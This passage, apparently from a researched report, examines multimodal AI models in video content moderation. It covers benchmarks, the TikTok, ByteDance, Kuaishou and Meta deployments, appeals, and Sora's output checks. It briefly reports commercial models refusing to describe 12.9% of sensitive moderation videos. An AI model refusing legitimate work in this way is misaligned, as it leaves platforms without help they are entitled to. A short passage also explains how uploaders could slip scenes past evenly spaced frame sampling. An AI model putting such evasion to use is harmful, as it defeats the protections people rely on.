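| From no hints to line graphs | 3,319 for which the models had hints | +4.2% | +3.6% |
| From line graphs to graphs and marked segments | 682 for which the models had hints | +7.0% | +14.3% |

These are relative changes, so a 10% rise would take precision from 60% to 66%, not 70%. Google didn't publish the starting values. The line graphs also cut review time by 14% for violating videos longer than ten minutes and by 20% for those over half an hour. The marked segments added 3% to review time, but reviewers marked 24% more violations per video.

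Hints can also bias reviewers, who may accept wrong ones or stop looking elsewhere. Deodhar and colleagues found little sign of either. Reviewers accepted 35% of the hints, close to the 40% expected to be correct given the models' settings, and 56% of the segments they marked didn't overlap with a hint.

Neither figure rules out bias. If 40 of 100 hints are correct, reviewers who accept 35 may have accepted 35 correct ones, or 20 correct ones and 15 wrong ones. To tell whether the 56% shows a problem, we would need to know how many violations reviewers find in the same places without hints. The improvement in precision and recall is better evidence against bias, because biased reviewers should agree less often with a careful expert. But the researchers describe the experts as "looking beyond" the hints, which suggests that the experts saw them too. If so, a misleading hint could have led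 the expert and the ordinary reviewers to the same mistake, and their agreement would have counted as an improvement.

A platform could test for bias directly by planting some wrong hints and withholding some correct ones. Such tests matter more with an AI judge, which can give a reviewer a verdict and a fluent explanation that may well be more persuasive than a peak on a graph. The platform should also have some reviewers work without seeing the model's output, as Google did when it evaluated later versions of its models on labels collected without model-generated segments.

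### When the labels change

Even a platform's own standard for reviewers can shift within a few months. In late 2025, the measured share of Instagram views containing nudity rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11%. Meta attributed the rise to changes in reviewer training and workflow. If Meta is right, reviewers were labelling roughly 50% more views as violations even though users were seeing much the same content.

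A change of that size can greatly change a judge's test results. Suppose reviewers label 650 items in a test set as violations, and a judge flags 600 items, including 520 of the 650. Its precision is 87% and its recall is 80%. After the reviewers are retrained, they label 1,000 items as violations, including the original 650 and 40 of the 80 flagged items they hadn't labeled as violations before. The judge's precision rises to 93% and its recall falls to 56%, although its decisions haven't changed.

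A platform that compares this year's AI judge with last year's reviewers could mistake a change in reviewer training for a difference between people and AI models. It can avoid this by having the current reviewers relabel part of the old test set.

### How a multimodal model takes in a video

Like older moderation systems, a multimodal model usually works from sampled frames and a transcript of the soundtrack. An encoder divides each frame into patches and converts them into tokens, the units a language model processes. The model receives these tokens along with the transcript, the video's title and description, and the policy, then produces a verdict.

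In *AI vs. Human Moderators*, Levi, Levi and colleagues (2025) used this method with models from OpenAI and Meta, but gave Google's Gemini models the video file itself because they can process video directly. Each model received a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the video featured alcohol, instead of one long policy. If a model answered yes to any question in a category, the video counted as a violation.

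*SafeWatch* (Chen, Pinto and colleagues, 2025) describes a model built specifically to judge videos against a set of written policies. General models can give more weight to a policy because of where it appears in the list, so the SafeWatch model processes each policy separately and at the same distance from the video. It then keeps only the parts of the frames most relevant to each policy. Discarding up to 90% of the visual tokens reduced accuracy by less than 1%.

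SafeWatch describes the video, then gives its verdict on each policy, and finally writes an explanation. A language model generates text in order, so an explanation that comes after the verdict can't have influenced it. In *Training-Free and Interpretable Hateful Video Detection via Multi-stage Adversarial Reasoning*, Yang, Zhang and Fu (2026) have a model describe the video neutrally and then argue for and against calling it hateful. A reviewer can learn more from arguments written before the verdict than from a justification written after it, although neither necessarily reflects what determined the verdict.

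The choice of frames limits what any of these models can judge. If software takes 16 evenly spaced frames from a ten-minute video, they are 37.5 seconds apart. A five-second scene that starts at a random moment has about a 13% chance (5/37.5) of containing one. The last column of the table assumes 256 tokens per frame, as in InternVL2, the model that SafeWatch builds on.

| Frames from a ten-minute video | Gap between frames | Chance of including a five-second scene | Visual tokens |
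|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 37.5 seconds | 13% | 4,096 |
| 60 | 10 seconds | 50% | 15,360 |
| 120 | 5 seconds | 100% | 30,720 |
| 600 | 1 second | 100% | 153,600 |

Even a frame from the scene may not show what happened, and the transcript will usually omit a gunshot or a scream.

Brief scenes are a smaller problem for some kinds of violation. In HateMM, the hateful parts lasted 1.71 minutes on average in videos that averaged 2.56 minutes, so 16 evenly spaced frames would typically include about ten from the hateful parts. But about a third of the footage is harmless. Yang, Chen and colleagues point out in *Revealing Temporal Label Noise in Multimodal Hateful Video Classification* that a single label for the whole video wrongly marks this footage as hateful. A classifier trained on such labels may learn to associate hatred with a harmless background.

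*Benchmarking Trustworthiness in Multimodal LLMs for Video Understanding*, by Wang, Chen and colleagues, includes a test with explicit segments inserted into otherwise safe videos, taking up 10 to 20% of each video. If the explicit material is one continuous segment, 16 evenly spaced frames will always include at least one frame from it. The five-second scene takes up less than 1% of a ten-minute video, so a model could do very well on this test and still miss the scene almost every time.

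Selecting frames by content works better than spacing them evenly. Levi and colleagues used software that takes a new frame whenever the shot changes, but a livestream filmed with a single camera may have no cuts. Chen and colleagues trained a small network to divide a video into events that might be unsafe, and took one frame from each. As in any cascade, the larger model may never receive a frame of a brief assault if the small network fails to separate the assault from the scene around it.

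### The Zefr comparison

Levi and colleagues made the most direct comparison of people and multimodal models on video. They work for Zefr, which sells brand-safety services that help advertisers avoid appearing next to unsuitable videos. Zefr therefore has a commercial interest in how well such models perform.

The study used 1,500 videos from TikTok, YouTube, Facebook and Instagram, with 500 for each of three categories: drugs, alcohol and tobacco; death, injury and military conflict; and children's content. About a third were in English, and the rest were in languages including Arabic, Spanish and Japanese. Professional reviewers judged up to the first 60 seconds of each video and found that 823 belonged to the category in question. A senior colleague checked a sample of their decisions. The six models received the same footage and had no training for the task.

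| | Precision | Recall | Recall for death, injury and conflict | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94% | 83% | 64% | $419 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 92% | 85% | 72% | $25 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 86% | 96% | 92% | $28 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 84% | 98% | 95% | $56 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 87% | 95% | 91% | $28 |
| Llama 3.2 11B Vision | 87% | 86% | 76% | $459 |
| Human reviewers | 98% | 97% | 96% | $974 |

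The best Gemini model found as many of the relevant videos as people did, but it wrongly flagged far more. GPT-4o wrongly flagged fewer videos but missed over a third of those showing death, injury or conflict. In that category, its F1 score was slightly lower with images than with text alone (0.76 against 0.77), while images raised the score of Gemini 2.0 Flash from 0.79 to 0.91. This may be because Gemini processes the video file directly, but the models differ in too many other ways to be sure.

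The human scores are probably too high. The reviewers produced the original labels, and the senior colleague checked their decisions rather than judging the videos afresh. A model that disagreed with a reviewer was therefore usually counted as wrong unless the colleague had corrected that label. A kappa of around 0.6, as in the studies of reviewer agreement, would be hard to reconcile with 98% accuracy. Some of the gap may be real, since it is easier to agree on whether a video features alcohol than on whether it is hateful. A fairer test would have a separate panel judge each disputed video without knowing which verdict came from a person.

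All six models wrongly flagged a Japanese video about caffeine addiction as drug content. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama did the same with a lawn care company's video titled "grass dealer", and the Gemini models classified a video about sex toys as children's content. None recognised a video of a person in a furry costume telling a children's story as children's content. But all six correctly flagged a video about Dexter, a fictional serial killer, that the human reviewer had missed.

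Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite cost about 2 cents per video and the human reviewers about 65 cents. Levi and colleagues suggest using a model as the first check and people as the second. In their test set, Gemini 2.0 Flash flagged about 960 of the 1,500 videos, so people would still have had to review 64% of them. If every review takes the same time, the total cost would have been about $680, a saving of 30% compared with human review alone. The saving would be much larger on a platform where most videos are harmless.

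All six models are now well out of date, so their prices and error rates aren't reliable estimates for current models. The weaknesses in the human benchmark would also affect a comparison with newer models.

### Tests with harder videos

Chen and colleagues compared SafeWatch with GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro on their own benchmark of real and AI-generated videos, on existing datasets, and on policies absent from SafeWatch's training. The table gives accuracy.

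| Test | SafeWatch | GPT-4o | Gemini 1.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own benchmark, real videos | 72.6% | 43.4% | 40.5% |
| Own benchmark, generated videos | 72.0% | 44.8% | 42.8% |
| XD-Violence | 93.8% | 92.2% | 94.0% |
| FakeSV (misinformation) | 71.9% | 50.5% | 43.4% |
| New policy on child safety | 81.8% | 77.0% | 46.9% |
| New policy on firearms | 87.8% | 85.6% | 86.9% |
| New policy on road accidents | 78.5% | 67.3% | 48.4% |

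SafeWatch scored 29 points higher than GPT-4o on real videos from its own benchmark, but only 2 points higher on XD-Violence and on the firearms policy. The researchers had trained it on other videos from the same benchmark, so it had learned the benchmark's categories and how its videos were labelled. AI models produced those labels by proposing and debating verdicts until they agreed, and people checked only a sample of each batch. A model trained on such labels can score well partly by repeating the labelling models' mistakes.

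GPT-4o's accuracy also depended heavily on how the researchers posed the task. It was 82% when they asked only for a verdict and category labels, without a description or explanation, so the 43% figure is a poor guide to how often the model could tell a safe video from an unsafe one.

SafeWatch's advantage on misinformation also needs careful interpretation. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that these models can't directly verify facts and that SafeWatch relies on cues in the video. A true report could contain the same cues as a typical fake.

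*HarmVideoBench* (Wu, Kang and colleagues, 2026), the most recent of these tests, evaluated 19 much newer models on 1,379 harmful videos, mostly in English or Chinese. For each video, a model received 12 frames and a transcript and answered three multiple-choice questions. The first was about what the video plainly shows, such as an assault. The second was about the message it conveys, for example through mocking narration. The third required outside knowledge, such as what a gesture means in a particular community or what could happen if someone imitated a stunt.

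| | What the video shows | What it conveys | What requires outside knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.0% | 84.6% | 65.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 95.4% | 83.4% | 63.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 94.7% | 82.9% | 63.2% |
| People | 98.9% | 97.5% | 96.2% |

The models were nearly as good as people at recognising what was on screen, but further behind at working out what it meant. They often answered the hardest questions by paraphrasing the video or choosing a general moral statement. They also did worse on those questions in Chinese, which Wu and colleagues attribute to weaker knowledge of local culture, slang and history.

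The gap between people and models is probably smaller than it appears in the table. The human figure is the average for four trained annotators who already knew the benchmark's policy. The researchers also discarded questions on which annotators couldn't agree, keeping 4,137 of 5,344, which removed many that people would have done badly on.

Familiarity with the test helped models too. Qwen3-VL-8B, a small open model, averaged 61.7% before training on similar questions and 80.5% after, slightly ahead of Claude Opus 4.7 at 80.3%. When it also used a method that retrieved background information from the training questions, it reached 84.4%, more than any of the larger models. A small model is unlikely to have learned that much about culture and history from 965 training videos, so it probably learned, at least in part, what kind of answer the questions called for.

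All the named models in the table were available by April 2026, and companies have released more capable ones since, so the remaining gaps may have narrowed. Moderation also doesn't require answering every question of this kind. To remove a video of an assault, a judge has to recognise the assault and apply the rule, but it may not need to predict what viewers will do next.

### When models disagree with each other

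Two AI judges can reach different verdicts on the same video under the same policy. Based on the figures from Levi and colleagues, GPT-4o must have flagged about 727 of the 1,500 videos, and Gemini 2.0 Flash about 957. Even if Gemini flagged every video that GPT-4o did, they would have disagreed about 230, so the minimum rate of disagreement is 15%. For death, injury and conflict, the minimum is 23%. An uploader's chance of keeping a video up could therefore depend heavily on which model the platform uses.

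Combining the two models could improve these figures only a little. If a platform acted only when both flagged a video, recall would be between 81% and 83%, compared with 83% for GPT-4o alone. Precision would be at least 94% and could be higher if the models made different mistakes, though the caffeine video shows that they sometimes make the same ones.

A single model can also change its verdicts when someone rephrases the policy without changing its meaning. Chen and colleagues shuffled and rephrased their policy definitions, and SafeWatch's accuracy was 65%, compared with about 72% in the main tests, while GPT-4o's stayed at around 43%. SafeWatch's design should make policy order irrelevant, so the rephrasing more likely caused the drop, though the two tests may have used different videos. Before a platform edits a policy for clarity, it should check how many verdicts the new wording changes.

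### What the benchmarks leave out

In the Zefr test, 55% of the videos belonged to the category reviewers were looking for. We can estimate the false positive rates from the published precision and recall, then apply them to uploads of which only 0.2% break the rules.

| | False positive rate in the test | Precision at a prevalence of 0.2% |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 23% | 0.9% |
| GPT-4o | 6% | 2.5% |
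| Human reviewers | 2.4% | 7% |

Professional reviewers probably aren't wrong about 93% of the videos they flag. The harmless videos in the test were presumably harder to judge than ordinary uploads, so all three false positive rates would be lower in practice. The test doesn't show how much lower, and a model's rate might fall more or less than a person's. HarmVideoBench can't be used to measure a false positive rate because every video in it is harmful. Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* reports results from enforcement instead. It says AI systems caught more than twice as much adult sexual solicitation as people did and reduced the rate of mistakes by over 60%.

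These tests also give a model one video at a time, without the uploader's history. A clip of a man loading a rifle means something different on a hunting channel than on an account that posted a threat the day before. Giving the model that history could correct some mistakes, but it could also make the model judge one user's video more harshly than an identical video from someone else. A benchmark without account histories can't measure either effect.

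Policies also change. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* notes that anyone who trains a model on its Bluesky posts would have to allow for changes in both content and policy, and suggests collecting new examples continuously. Chen and colleagues tested a simple policy change by declaring one previously banned subcategory safe. On this test, SafeWatch was 64.5% accurate and GPT-4o was 41.7% accurate. These results are a reason to test whether an AI judge follows an edited rule before relying on the judge to apply it.

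Finally, users can adapt their videos to get past the judge, which a fixed benchmark doesn't measure. If a judge catches 98% of altered copies of a banned video, and its mistakes are independent, someone who tries 50 different alterations has a 64% chance of getting at least one through. If the judge always takes 16 frames at the same evenly spaced points in a ten-minute video, an uploader who works this out could also hide a scene of up to 37 seconds between two of them. Shifting the frames by a random amount each time would give the judge about a 99% chance of sampling a 37-second scene, without extra computation. It would still miss a five-second scene 87% of the time.

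## Multimodal models already moderating on platforms

TikTok, its parent company ByteDance and the Chinese video platform Kuaishou have published papers on multimodal models that they use to moderate ordinary uploads. The papers explain how the systems work and give some results from live use, which a benchmark can't provide. Meta has published much less about its newer models, but its users and staff have described what happened as the company began to rely on them.

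### A cheap first check before the model

Running a multimodal model on every upload would cost a large platform too much. *Filter-And-Refine* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes the cascade that TikTok uses instead. The first stage, a router, keeps a bank of "seed" videos that represent known kinds of violation. Software picks some seeds by grouping similar high-risk videos, and annotators pick others. The router turns each upload into an embedding, a list of numbers representing its content, and passes the video on only if its embedding is close to a seed's. Unlike a perceptual hash, an embedding can also match different footage of similar things. The router discards 97.5% of traffic.

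The second stage, the ranker, is a multimodal model built on Mistral-7B, a small open language model. It receives the video's visual content and a question, and answers yes or no. The software then converts the scores that the model gave to the two possible answers, s_yes and s_no, into a probability:

p = e^(s_yes) / (e^(s_yes) + e^(s_no))

For example, if the score for "yes" is higher by 1, p is 73%. TikTok can set a threshold for p, as it would for a classifier.

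The researchers trained the ranker on 300,000 examples, split equally among general questions about images, descriptions of videos, and moderation decisions. Training took about 20 hours on eight graphics processors and used 2% as much human-labelled data as TikTok's conventional classifier.

They then tested the ranker on 50,000 random videos that the router had passed. Its best F1 score was 61 out of 100, compared with 37 for a conventional classifier and 31 for a similar multimodal model without the extra training. If precision and recall were equal, a score of 61 would mean that 39% of the flagged videos broke no rules and the ranker missed 39% of the violations.

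These scores also imply that at most 19% of the test videos broke the rules. If π is the share that did, a model that flags everything has 100% recall and a precision of π, so its F1 score is 2π/(1 + π). Any model can be set to flag everything, so the untrained model's best score, 31, must be at least that high, which limits π to 19%. Of a million uploads, the router would pass 25,000 to the ranker, and at least 20,000 of those would break no rules.

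The test can't measure how many violations the router discarded. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the router may miss some. The risk is probably greatest for new kinds of violation, because a video that resembles no seed never reaches the model that might have detected the violation. TikTok can add a seed for a new kind of violation, but only once someone has found an example.

In a live trial on 12 kinds of violation, the system took 41% more actions on average, with increases ranging from 22% to 66%, and precision improved by 19%. The paper doesn't give the starting precision, so the number of wrong actions could have risen or fallen. The table starts from 1,000 actions and assumes the 19% is a relative change.

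| Precision before | Precision after | Correct actions | Wrong actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60% | 500 → 842 | 500 → 571 |
| 60% | 71% | 600 → 1,010 | 400 → 403 |
| 80% | 95% | 800 → 1,347 | 200 → 66 |

Correct actions rise by 68% in every row, but users would have faced more wrong actions in the first row and far fewer in the last. The researchers put the computation required at 1.5% of what running the ranker on all traffic would take.

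### Turning videos into descriptions

ByteDance replaced more than 1,000 models, each for a particular policy, with one model that describes videos in words (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, *UNIVID*, 2026). A typical caption describes a boxing match with adult content and a web link laid over the picture, then names the policy the video may violate.

ByteDance built its own model partly because commercial models are trained to avoid sensitive material. GPT-4.1 refused to describe 12.9% of the videos in some tests. The company had GPT-4o write draft captions, and trained annotators corrected them and linked each violation to ByteDance's internal rules.

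The system uses the model in three ways. A risk filter combines the caption with the title, on-screen text and other signals to find suspicious videos. A smaller version of the model, UNIVID-Lite, then approves each one or names the policy it violates. ByteDance can also train a detector for a new trend, such as a dangerous challenge, from fewer than 50 examples.

On ByteDance's own benchmark, UNIVID's captions included only 54% of the events that made videos break the rules. Gemini 2.5 Pro's captions included 55% and GPT-4.1's 36%, though both models are now out of date. Gemini may have had an advantage because the researchers also used it to grade the captions. UNIVID's main advantage was its price of about $180 per million videos, compared with $3,444 for Gemini.

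Yang and colleagues present the captions as evidence that people can check. However, the instructions for UNIVID-Lite include the frames, title, speech transcript, on-screen text, and the uploader's region, nickname and profile, but not the caption. A reviewer who finds the caption convincing may therefore learn little about why UNIVID-Lite removed the video. The profile information could also lead UNIVID-Lite to treat identical videos from two users differently.

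According to the paper's summary, the system reduced missed violations by 42.7% and wrongful actions by 37.0%. These are relative changes, so they don't show how common the errors were. The share of views that went to missed violations fell from 0.255% to 0.146%, or by 1,090 views per million. The "overkill rate" fell from 35.4% to 22.3%.

The researchers don't define overkill. It is probably the share of actions that were wrong, because a platform that removed a third of all its harmless videos would hardly function. If that's right, more than one action in five was still a mistake after the improvement. Both results come from a simulation rather than live enforcement.

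The paper reports one live result. After ByteDance added the new risk filter, precision rose from 35.9% to 75.6% and "violation hit volume" rose by 11.5%. If that volume includes everything the system flagged, then for every 1,000 earlier flags there were now 1,115, and the wrong ones fell from 641 to 272. If it includes only real violations, the wrong ones fell further. This is better evidence than the simulation, although a starting precision of 35.9% is inconsistent with an overkill rate of 35.4% unless the two figures cover different decisions.

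ByteDance also tried to catch more violations by showing the model similar past cases. This variant, UNIVID-RAG, searches about 100,000 descriptions of earlier violations and includes the three most similar ones in the model's instructions. In the simulation, it improved recall on videos that the main system tended to miss, but it also had a drawback.

| | Earlier system | UNIVID-Lite | UNIVID-Lite with past cases |
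|---|---|---|---|
| Share of videos flagged | 1.38% | 1.34% | 1.48% |
| Precision | 76.0% | 85.4% | 78.3% |
| Recall on hard-to-catch violations | 39.3% | 51.1% | 53.6% |

The paper calls the first row the "violation rate", which presumably means the share of videos flagged. If so, adding past cases finds about 145 more violations per million videos and wrongly flags about 1,255 more permitted ones. That is worthwhile only if missing a violation does nearly nine times as much harm as wrongly removing a video, which might be true for child abuse but not for most rules. All the retrieved examples are violations, which may make the model more likely to flag a video. ByteDance could test this by including similar videos that reviewers had approved.

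Because the system samples frames, Yang and colleagues warn that a violation confined to a single frame may get past it.

### Learning from cases at Kuaishou

Kuaishou's system, KuaiMod, relies on precedents even more openly. Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *VLM as Policy*, compare it to common law, in which judges follow earlier cases. They trained a model with seven billion parameters on 24,562 labelled videos. The model describes the video, checks the text and speech for violations, and uses viewers' comments if the result is still unclear.

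KuaiMod classified 92% of 1,000 test videos correctly, compared with 76% for GPT-4o. KuaiMod's precision was 97% and its recall 85%. But the permitted videos came from a set of high-quality videos that nobody had reported, and the violating ones from videos that users had reported, disliked or criticised heavily. The researchers also kept only videos whose labels were consistent. The test therefore contained few of the borderline videos that make moderation difficult.

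The live trial covered two Kuaishou services, each with over 10 million daily users. KuaiMod examined only videos that users had reported more than five times, and Kuaishou stopped promoting those that the model judged to be violations. The rate of user reports fell by 24% on one service and 19% on the other, while the number of daily users barely changed.

Lower report rates don't prove that KuaiMod chose the right videos. All the candidates had attracted reports, so demoting some of them at random would also have reduced reports to some extent. Demoting an unpopular but permitted political video could count as a success in this trial. To test KuaiMod's choices, Kuaishou would need a second comparison group, in which it demoted the same number of heavily reported videos at random, and people to check a sample of KuaiMod's decisions. The paper gives no rate of wrongful demotions.

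Kuaishou has a partial safeguard against treating users' dislike of a video as a violation. When the model's verdict conflicts with users' reactions, human reviewers check the video before it becomes a training example. If they agree with the model that an unpopular video is allowed, the example explains why. A few hundred such cases are enough to update the model each day. The service runs on 48 consumer graphics cards and handles about 600,000 videos a day.

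All three systems learn the rules mainly from labelled cases, so none is quite an AI judge in the sense of a general model that applies a written policy. In TikTok's tests, adding a definition of the violation to the question lowered the ranker's best F1 score from 61.3 to 60.8, and the instructions for UNIVID-Lite contain no policy text. The three systems' results support using multimodal models as better classifiers, but are much weaker evidence that a platform can change its moderation by editing a sentence in its policy.

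### Meta moves reviews from people to models

When Meta announced its more advanced systems in March 2026, it promised to deploy them only once they consistently outperformed its existing methods. It also said people would keep a key role in the most serious decisions, such as appeals against disabled accounts. In early tests, the systems stopped 5,000 login-theft attempts a day that no review team had caught, and cut views of advertisements with scams and other serious violations by 7%. Neither result measures how much the systems wrongly blocked.

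In June, the Financial Times reported that language models had replaced half of all human review requests at Meta, according to heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026). Meta planned to have the models handle 90% of requests for certain types of content by the end of the year. Both figures are shares of review tasks, not jobs, despite the title of Hutchinson's *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* (2026).

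Meta had trained the models partly on people's past decisions in appeals. The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast* adds that Meta had been using Google's Gemini and told staff to switch to its own model, Muse Spark. An insider said the models still removed or hid harmless posts and had too little oversight for such a rapid change. Staff also complained that Meta had too few measures of the models' performance, which the company denied.

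Users were already complaining about losing their accounts. The Oversight Board's *Account Ban For Targeting Public Figures* (2026), published on 4 June, drew more than 750 public comments. Many came from people who said that Meta had falsely accused them of posting child sexual exploitation material, or that even their appeals seemed to have been decided by software. People with a grievance were the most likely to comment, so the number of comments doesn't measure how often bans were wrong.

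A platform that removes too many innocent accounts can still miss serious threats, as happened in this case. An Instagram user had posted two images with a bullseye over a journalist's face, and Meta failed to review either promptly. It banned the account only after the journalist complained to Meta employees she knew. The Board upheld the ban but criticised the delay.

In July, the New York Times described several people who had lost their accounts. *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026) recounts the case of Camille Hanson, who teaches English from Portugal and had nearly a million followers. In March, Meta accused her of breaking its rules on fraud. It rejected her appeal a week later and told her she could not request another review. According to Notebookcheck, the company never told her which post was the problem. More than 60,000 users have signed a petition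 asking Meta to explain its bans and have humans review appeals.

Meta replied that its older tools had banned all five accounts the newspaper had asked about. That is plausible, because the problem predates the announcement. The OECD's *Meta's AI Moderation Wrongly Bans Thousands of Instagram and Facebook Users* (2025) describes thousands of wrongful suspensions by August 2025. These cases are therefore poor evidence against the newer models, but Meta's reply doesn't explain why the appeals failed to correct the original bans.

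Meta staff spoke to the Guardian in November. The newspaper reported that layoffs had left "skeleton teams", some of which had lost half or two-thirds of their members (Heer, 2026, *Meta Insiders Concerned Over A.I. Content Moderation Push*). Employees said the software struggled with nuance, especially outside English. One said that even users who knew someone at Meta now found it much harder to reach anyone who could help (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*).

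The layoffs and the new models came at the same time, so these accounts don't show the effect of either one alone. With fewer people to correct mistakes, users would have a worse experience even if the models made no more mistakes than the reviewers they replaced. The cuts also went beyond moderation. The Next Web's *Meta planned to cut some teams by 60%* reports, citing a Reuters investigation, that Meta planned to replace much of its employees' work with AI agents but dropped the most aggressive part of the plan because the technology did not perform as well as expected.

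Repro Uncensored, a group that monitors online censorship, has the closest thing to a count. It recorded 210 account takedowns on Meta's platforms in 2025 and 657 in the first half of 2026, according to *Meta insiders warn AI moderation push risks sweeping political consequences* (2026). The monthly rate rose about sixfold. Meta may have taken down more accounts, or more people may have known to report their cases to the group. The count also doesn't show how many takedowns were mistakes.

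### Are Meta's models better than its reviewers?

Against these complaints, Meta cites tests in which its newer systems made 13% fewer mistakes than people on average and found 10% more actual violations. If both figures are right, moving a threshold alone could not have produced both gains.

The improvement in precision would still be modest. If reviewers remove 1,000 posts and 100 of those removals are mistakes, the models would make 990 correct removals and 87 mistaken ones, raising precision from 90% to 92%. This assumes that "mistakes" means wrong removals and that the 13% refers to their number. Meta has not made either point clear.

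An average can also hide a decline for some users. If people made 100 mistakes in English and 100 in other languages, and the models made 60 and 114, the total would fall by 13%, but speakers of other languages would be worse off. Such a result would be consistent with both Meta's figure and its employees' complaints.

Total mistakes could rise as well. If the 13% is a reduction in mistakes per decision, the models would make more mistakes in total than people once they handled over 15% more decisions, because 1.15 × 0.87 is about 1. Models can review far more posts than people can, so Meta could easily exceed that.

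To check the comparison, outsiders would need the counts behind these percentages for both people and models, broken down by policy and language. They would also need to know how Meta chose the test posts and how much time the reviewers had. Meta would have to name the model it tested, because results for Gemini may not hold for Muse Spark. The people who label samples for Meta's *Precision metric* could judge the disputed posts without knowing whether a person or a model had made each decision, and Meta could let outside researchers repeat the exercise on a sample.

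Until then, outsiders can't verify the numbers from Meta's tests or calculate error rates from the details its users and staff provide. The tests are some evidence that the models make good first decisions. The complaints are stronger evidence about what happens after a wrong decision, because a single well-documented case is enough to show that an appeal process can fail.

### TikTok's moderators

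TikTok has faced a similar dispute over jobs. In August 2025, it put several hundred trust and safety jobs in the UK at risk as it moved work to other offices and contractors and relied more on AI. TikTok said this would make moderation more effective, and that automation already accounted for over 85% of the content it removed for breaking its rules. The Communication Workers Union argued that the AI replacing people was immature and would endanger users. TikTok moderators in Berlin had gone on strike over similar plans the month before.

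The 85% figure counts wrong removals along with right ones and doesn't measure how difficult the remaining 15% are, so it can't settle the argument. The union had a clear interest in protecting its members' jobs, but moderators also see mistakes that never appear in a company's published totals.

Ofcom's codes of practice under the UK's Online Safety Act expect large services to set targets for the speed and accuracy of moderation, and to provide enough resources to meet them. The Act doesn't require platforms to employ a particular number of moderators, so TikTok can replace people with software that works as well. But TikTok sets the targets itself, so meeting them would reassure the public only if it also published the targets and the results.

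### Who should hear an appeal?

An appeal corrects a mistake only if the second judge is likely to detect something the first one missed. The same model will usually repeat its verdict. Even a different model would repeat about 45% of the first one's mistakes if both were wrong 10% of the time and their errors were as correlated as those Kohli measured.

In an appeal, new information can help more than a new model. The Oversight Board wants users to be able to explain in writing why a decision was wrong. An uploader could point out, for example, that a violent clip comes from a news report. In other cases the important evidence isn't in the post. Constantin describes how hackers seized the accounts of Athenia Rodney, a community organiser, who then lost them over alleged child exploitation material. A judge that looked only at the posts might have judged them correctly and still banned the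 wrong person. It would have needed the account's login history to decide her appeal correctly.

The Board also asks platforms to prioritize human review in "edge cases" and to tell users what part automation played. If a platform sends people only the appeals where its model has low confidence, it will miss mistakes the model made with high confidence, such as the one about the Al-Shifa video. Selecting appeals by how much the user stands to lose avoids this problem. For example, a person could review every appeal against a permanent ban, while software handled disputes over single comments.

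Meta's March promise pointed in that direction, and the company says that people do handle such decisions. Users whose appeals failed within days suspect otherwise but cannot check. The EU's Digital Services Act requires qualified staff to supervise decisions on these complaints and forbids fully automated ones. But a person who approves hundreds of a model's recommendations a day might satisfy that rule while adding little independent judgment. Some users never get as far as a review. Poynter's *A hyperlocal news page falls victim to Facebook’s AI* (2026) quotes Oversight Board member Michael McConnell, who found appeal mechanisms "opaque, impractical or unavailable".

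Automating appeals also makes it harder for a platform to detect its own mistakes. When people review appeals, a sudden rise in reversals can reveal a faulty classifier or a wrong entry in a hash bank. If a model similar to the original one reviews them instead, reversals may stay low because both models make the same mistakes. The platform also loses a source of training data. Meta, for example, trained its models partly on people's decisions in appeals. Models trained on earlier models' decisions may repeat their mistakes.

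A platform can limit this damage by having people review a random sample of rejected appeals without seeing the model's decisions. If software rejects 10,000 appeals and reviewers would have granted 40 out of a sample of 400, about 1,000 of the rejections were probably wrong, give or take 300. The platform could then restore the 40 posts or accounts, look for similar cases among the other 9,600 appeals, and decide which kinds of appeal to stop leaving to software.

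## AI models as filters on the output of other AI systems

A company that runs a video generator can stop a video from reaching anyone, including the person who asked for it, whereas a platform that refuses a banned video leaves the uploader with the file. In other respects the company's job is harder. Every video is new, the user may be the only person who ever watches it, and a user who gets a refusal can try again within seconds.

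### The checks around a video generator

Suppose a user uploads a photograph of a friend and asks for a ten-second clip of the friend losing a street fight. OpenAI's *Sora 2 System Card* (2025) describes the checks on such requests in Sora 2, a model that generated video and sound together.

Text and image classifiers first examined the prompt and any uploaded picture. If they flagged a violation, Sora generated nothing. This request would probably have failed at this stage, because at launch OpenAI restricted uploads of photographs containing realistic people. It also blocked videos of real people unless they had agreed to appear through a feature called cameo.

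If a request passed the first checks, Sora made the video, and a second set of checks examined it before release. These used frames from the video, a transcript of the sound and a written description of the scene. Some were classifiers for child sexual abuse material. Another, the part of the system most like an AI judge, was a multimodal model that OpenAI had trained to reason about its content policies. The system card mentions only transcripts of the sound, so the checks may have missed a scream or a gunshot unless its cause or effect was visible.

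The system then blocked the video or released it with a watermark and hidden data about its origin. OpenAI also set stricter thresholds for Sora's public feed, so users could receive some videos that the app wouldn't show to others.

After release, OpenAI used software and human reviewers to look for patterns of misuse across an account. This can reveal misuse that no check on a single video could detect. For example, ten clips of the same classmate might each be harmless but together amount to harassment. OpenAI could remove videos or penalise the account, and it told users when it did so and let them respond.

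Sora has been unavailable since April 2026, according to a notice on OpenAI's *Launching Sora responsibly* (2025), but the company's image generators have similar checks. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026) describes a language model that first checks the request, and a multimodal model that then checks the prompt together with any uploaded pictures, and later the finished image. Checking the prompt and pictures together is important for edits, because a holiday photograph and a request to change someone's clothes are usually harmless separately, but together they may be an attempt to undress a real person.

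### Results for video and images

To test Sora's output checks, OpenAI collected thousands of prompts from people who were trying to get forbidden videos. It ran the prompts through a version of the model that doesn't refuse requests, then measured how many of the unsafe videos the checks blocked and how many of the harmless ones they let through.

| Category | Unsafe videos blocked | Harmless videos allowed |
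|---|---|---|
| Sexual content, no real person's likeness | 96.0% | 96.2% |
| Sexual content, with a real person's likeness | 98.4% | 97.6% |
| Self-harm | 99.7% | 94.6% |
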